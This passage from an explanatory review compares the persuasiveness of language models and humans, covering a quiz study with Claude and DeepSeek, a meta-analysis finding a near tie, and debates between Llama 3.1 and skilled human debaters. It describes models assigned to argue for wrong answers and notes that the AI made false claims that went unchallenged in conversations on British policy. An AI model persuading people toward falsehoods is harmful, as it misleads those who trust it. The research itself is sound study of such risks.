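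The models also lost influence as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The drop came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. If quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice on later questions 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. Human persuaders did not lose influence after the same experience.

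This drop looks like the discount a sensible listener should apply to a persuader who can argue well for anything. Quiz takers who already knew an answer could catch the model arguing against it, and they seem to have trusted it less afterwards. The people who argued about British policy had fewer chances to catch it. But quiz takers who were very sure of the right answer may have been harder to persuade from the start, so catching the model may not have caused all of the drop.

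Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it sounded more certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. Yet DeepSeek used these words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. In the experiments on British policy, the AI used fewer of them than the humans and was still more persuasive. Sounding certain may help in a quick quiz, but it doesn't explain the AI's lead in general.

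### Why some studies found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, and the true average is probably between 0.05 in the humans' favour and 0.09 in the models'.

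Although the average difference was zero, the individual results varied far more than chance would explain. About three-quarters of that variation seems to reflect real differences, so the models were probably more persuasive than humans in some studies and less persuasive in others.

The researchers stopped collecting studies in May 2025, before any of the experiments on British policy. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were far less capable than the models in those experiments. Seven of the 12 tested a single written message. In some studies, people only rated how effective a message seemed, which may not match how much it changes people's minds.

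Single messages probably favour humans, or at least remove an advantage of the machine. A person can spend all afternoon writing a leaflet, so the machine's speed doesn't help it. If the leaflet has to be 200 words long, the machine can't win by writing more either. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports a result that fits this. In an experiment with 4,955 people, GPT-4's written messages about American politics rivalled those of human persuasion experts and did better on some issues, but the model had no general lead like the one in the British conversations.

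When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the type of model, the subject and the format together, models did about half a standard deviation better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages. That also fits, but they estimated all three effects from only 12 results, and they warn that the patterns they found may be noise.

Skilled humans and a language model nearly tied in debates, even though debates have several turns. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) held 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a large freely available model, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Judges thought it was generally clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing or original, and no better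 at using evidence.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so a newer model might have done better. Debates also differ from the other experiments because the model faces a skilled opponent, who can point out a weak claim before the judges decide. In the conversations about British policy, participants heard only one side, and nobody pointed out which of the AI's 37 claims were false.

AI kept its lead even against world champions, so the skill of the human persuaders doesn't explain why these studies disagree. The model's capability and how much it can say without a reply seem to matter more. These factors don't explain everything, since DeepSeek wrote more than three times as many words as the humans in the quiz and was hardly more persuasive. A quiz question may need only one good reason, and more words add little after that.
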